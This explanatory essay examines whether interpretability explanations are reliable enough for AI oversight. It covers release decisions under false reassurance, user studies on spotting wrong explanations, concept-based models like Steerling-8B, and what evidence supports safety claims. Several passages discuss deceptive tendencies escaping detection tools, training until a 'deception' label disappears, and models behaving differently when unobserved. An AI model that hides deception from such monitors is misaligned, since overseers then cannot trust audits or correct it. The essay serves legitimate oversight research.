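If H is 99 times D, the developer should delay whenever p is above 1%.

Suppose that 5% of models have a dangerous tendency and that the tool raises an alarm for 10% of safe ones. In the developer's test, the tool found 90% of the planted hazards, all of which had ordinary names. But suppose half of all hazards have no name, and the tool finds only 10% of those. Its true detection rate is then 50%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how large the effect can be.

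| Probability that the model is dangerous | What the developer believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| After a clean report | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| After an alarm | 32% | 21% |

After a clean report, the developer releases the model because 0.6% is below the 1% limit, although the true figure is nearly three times the limit. The unnamed hazards also make alarms less informative, but they don't change the decision here, since both 32% and 21% are far above 1%. It is still right to delay after every alarm, even though almost four in five are false in this example. False reassurance is therefore the more serious error when a release is hard to reverse.

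An alarm needs to be right more often when acting on it can also do harm. If wrongly stopping an AI agent does as much damage as wrongly letting it continue, stopping it is justified only when the alarm is right more than 50% of the time. An alarm that is right 21% of the time isn't enough reason to stop the agent, but it is still a good reason to look more closely.

| Decision | Result of false reassurance | Result of false alarm | More serious error |
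|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | A dangerous tendency reaches every user | A safe model comes out late | False reassurance, usually by far |
| Stopping an agent at work | Damage continues | Useful work stops, and staff learn to ignore alarms | False reassurance if the damage is permanent, otherwise often false alarm |
| Explaining an incident | The cause remains | Developers correct a motive that the model never had | Neither, as the incident can recur in both cases |
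| Accepting a diagnosis | A doctor trusts an answer based on the scanner | A doctor rejects a correct answer based on a real but unfamiliar sign | Depends on the disease and the treatment |
| Approving a credit model | Unlawful bias goes unnoticed | The bank drops a fair and accurate model | False reassurance for applicants |

A false alarm can also lead to false reassurance. Suppose a developer sees a tool label an activation "deception" and trains the model until the label disappears. The training may change the model's calculation, or only change the activation enough to produce a different label. If the original label was wrong, its disappearance would make the next audit look better without showing whether the model deceives anyone.

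Nobody knows how often each error occurs in practice. The tests with planted behaviours give detection rates for hazards that researchers could name, but there is no comparable figure for the rest. Hazards that have no name might be a tiny share of the total, in which case the developer's 0.6% would be nearly right.

### Whether readers notice

Wrong explanations would do less harm if people could spot them. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and an imaginary AI for railway safety. Participants saw a photograph of someone near railway tracks, the AI's verdict ("dangerous" or "not dangerous"), and five snippets from other photographs that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. Müller had chosen the snippets by hand so that they matched the photograph in some ways and not in others. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0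 to 100.

| If the photograph shows someone walking on the tracks, the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Encouragingly, the ratings fell sharply when the snippets did not reflect people's position relative to the tracks, which matters most for safety. Müller had also expected people to value an AI that generalised by recognising that anyone on the tracks is in danger, whatever they are doing, but they rated it the same as one that consistently mistook walking for standing. Participants also wrote a short label for each set of snippets, and when the action was consistently wrong, only 35% of their labels mentioned an action.

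The AI's verdict affected the ratings more than its explanation did. Participants gave the AI 44 to 51 points when they agreed with it, even if the snippets matched only the clothing, and 33 to 41 points when they disagreed, even if the snippets matched precisely. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Müller had told participants that they could take the correctness of the verdict into account. But it makes a good rating for an AI weak evidence that its explanations are good.

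Participants noticed errors about a feature they already knew was important, and they could see the mismatch by comparing two sets of pictures. Neither condition holds for the mushroom classifier. Someone who sees a red mushroom and the explanation "red cap" finds that they match, because the mismatch is between the explanation and what the network relies on. People are also unlikely to already know that a hazard is important if it has no name. The participants came mainly from a university's volunteer pool. Railway experts might do better on railways, but expertise wouldn't make the speckle visible.

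*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. The explanations were of individual answers, either written by a language model or shown as heatmaps, so the results bear only indirectly on tools that report concepts. In one experiment, 27 students had to work out the missing picture in visual patterns. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation.

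| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation raised confidence slightly, by about a fifth of a point, but did not improve accuracy.

In another experiment, 100 students each tried ten puzzles. Twenty worked alone, and four groups of 20 each got a different kind of help from an AI that got four of the ten wrong. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% of those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. This is not strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors, because the groups were small, the difference between the types of help wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy was similar.

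The result was very different for questions about the logic of written arguments, taken from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI again answered six out of ten correctly.

| Help given | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
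| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both kinds of judgement, and students who saw them did better than the AI alone. Explanations evidently don't always make people too trusting, but these students still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, though they caution that the two tasks also used different models and that the explanations differed in other ways. For oversight, it also matters that everything needed to check an LSAT explanation is on the page, so a reader can follow the argument and find the flaw. A reader told that "the model is planning to soften bad news" has nothing comparable to check the claim against. In this respect, overseeing a model through explanations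 of its internals seems closer to checking explanations of the visual puzzles, or even harder.

Giving people the evidence behind an explanation may help with oversight. For a tool that reports "red cap", that evidence would include the results of recolouring the caps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for the evidence.

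### Explanations as leads

Many researchers would answer that nobody should take an explanation as a finding. Even an unfaithful explanation can suggest an idea, which investigators then test by other means. The audits support this view, because AI agents found a planted objective more often with a natural language autoencoder than without one, even though many statements in the texts it produces are false.

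Testing explanations with experiments is a good defence against false alarms, because an alarm attracts attention. If the label "deception" leads an investigator to run the right experiment, the result can show that the label was wrong. Testing protects poorly against false reassurance, because investigators don't follow up reports that raise no concerns, so they don't run the experiment that would expose the error.

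A lead should also be better than what investigators would have thought of anyway. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models, given only a description of a behaviour, could often guess the published cause that researchers had drawn from such texts. A tool that mostly returns familiar ideas helps least when those ideas are wrong. It may even do harm, because testing "red cap", "white gills" and "ring on the stem" takes time that investigators could spend looking for something else.

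The defence works best for teams that set aside some effort for cases that no label explains, such as a smooth red mushroom that the model classifies as edible. Those cases give them a reason to keep looking even after a report finds no problems.

### The comparison with idealised models

Another reply is that every science uses models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but engineers use it because its predictions for air at ordinary pressures are within about 1% of the truth. Perhaps "red cap" can likewise explain how a classifier behaves, even if it is strictly false.

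The comparison is partly fair, since every explanation simplifies. But the gas law is trustworthy because physicists know where it fails. Its errors are large at high pressure or when the gas is close to becoming liquid, and other equations correct for them.

"Red cap" can pass the same test over a limited range, because it predicts the mushroom classifier's answer for nearly all ordinary photographs. It fails for recoloured caps, where the answer seldom changes. It is therefore a reasonable idealisation to say that the cap's colour predicts the answer for photographs like those in the collection, but not to say that the model classifies by colour.

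Overseers often need to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, such as when it has more power or believes that nobody is watching. An idealisation fitted to ordinary behaviour is least reliable in those situations, and most explanations of networks don't state the range in which they hold. Stating that range would make the defence of these explanations as idealisations much stronger, but it would also rule out using some of them for the decisions where people most want them.

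### Models built around named concepts

The third reply is to build models whose explanations are right by design, instead of working with explanations that may be wrong, as the other two do. Concept bottleneck models do this for small sets of concepts, and developers have started to apply the idea to language models.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. (One of them is Julius Adebayo, who led the study of planted shortcuts.) It fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. No large enough list of concepts existed, so the team built one:

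1. They started from millions of documents and extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags.
2. They merged these into over 33,000 concepts.
3. They trained an annotator to label passages with the concepts, and used it on more than a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
4. They trained the language model to predict those concepts along with the text.

The model's score for each possible word is then exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, a channel for unnamed information, and a remainder. Overseers can see how much each contributed, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

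Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the drop in performance, the usual objection to such constraints, was small and didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The part of the model that handles concepts has 4% of its parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of their output through them.

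This improves on explaining a model after training, because the model must use its concept directions to produce an answer. It also keeps unnamed information separate, much as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, so the explanation can include how much it leaves unexplained.

An exact sum still doesn't guarantee that the names are right. In the mushroom classifier, a typical red cap has an activation of (1, 0.9), for colour and speckle, and a score of 0.91 for "poisonous". Suppose a model built in this way had learned the "red cap" direction (0.74, 0.67), the difference of averages from earlier, and kept its unnamed channel perpendicular to it. The activation lies entirely along that direction, so the sum would be

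0.91 = 0.91 ("red cap") + 0 (unnamed)

The arithmetic is exact, but the colour contributes only 0.1, and the speckle contributes the other 0.81. Keeping the unnamed channel perpendicular doesn't help, because the speckle is already inside the named direction. Editing the input text can test whether Steerling-8B's concepts contain much of this leakage. Better concept predictions don't answer this question, because speckle makes "red cap" easier to predict.

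The names also come from document tags, so they cover what people write about. A calculation that nobody writes about would have to go into the unnamed channel or appear under a related name. And the remedy helps only with models built this way. An eight-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and overseers still have to deal with the much larger models that companies have already released.

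### What each kind of evidence supports

The checking procedure for a single explanation produces evidence of different strengths, and each supports a different claim. For the explanation "red cap", they are:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation makes sense to a reader | Redness is worth testing | Everything |
| The label predicts when a pattern is active, even among close alternatives such as smooth red caps | The network contains information that goes with redness | The network may not use it |
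| Changing the pattern inside the network changes the answer | The network relies on something in that pattern | The name may be wrong |
| Changing the colour, with its rivals fixed, changes the answer | The network relies on redness in photographs like these | Other features may matter more |
| The named concepts predict the network's answers on edited and unusual photographs | Little else mattered in the cases tested | New cases may differ |

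People often use evidence from near the top of the table to support claims from near the bottom. When a bank tells an applicant that a short credit history led to the refusal, it makes a claim about what would have happened with a longer one. That claim needs the fourth kind of evidence, which the bank can get fairly easily by changing only the length of the credit history in the application and running the model again.

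A doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis needs the same kind of evidence about the visible sign that the tool reports. For judging the model as a whole, its accuracy at new hospitals may be more useful than any explanation, because a network that relies on the scanner will probably do worse there whether or not anyone can name the trace the scanner leaves.

Claims that a model is safe to release are the hardest to support, because they require showing that dangerous tendencies are absent. A tool may find no sign of deception simply because it can't detect deception. Developers can test this by planting deceptive tendencies and measuring how many the tool finds. If it finds 90% of them, finding none in the model to be released is stronger evidence that the model has none, but only for tendencies like the planted ones. To say anything about hazards that have no name, developers would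 also have to report how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts failed to predict, particularly in situations unlike the tests. None of this evidence justifies the claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies, so a decision to release it has to rest partly on limits to what the model can do and on safeguards that work whatever its motives are.
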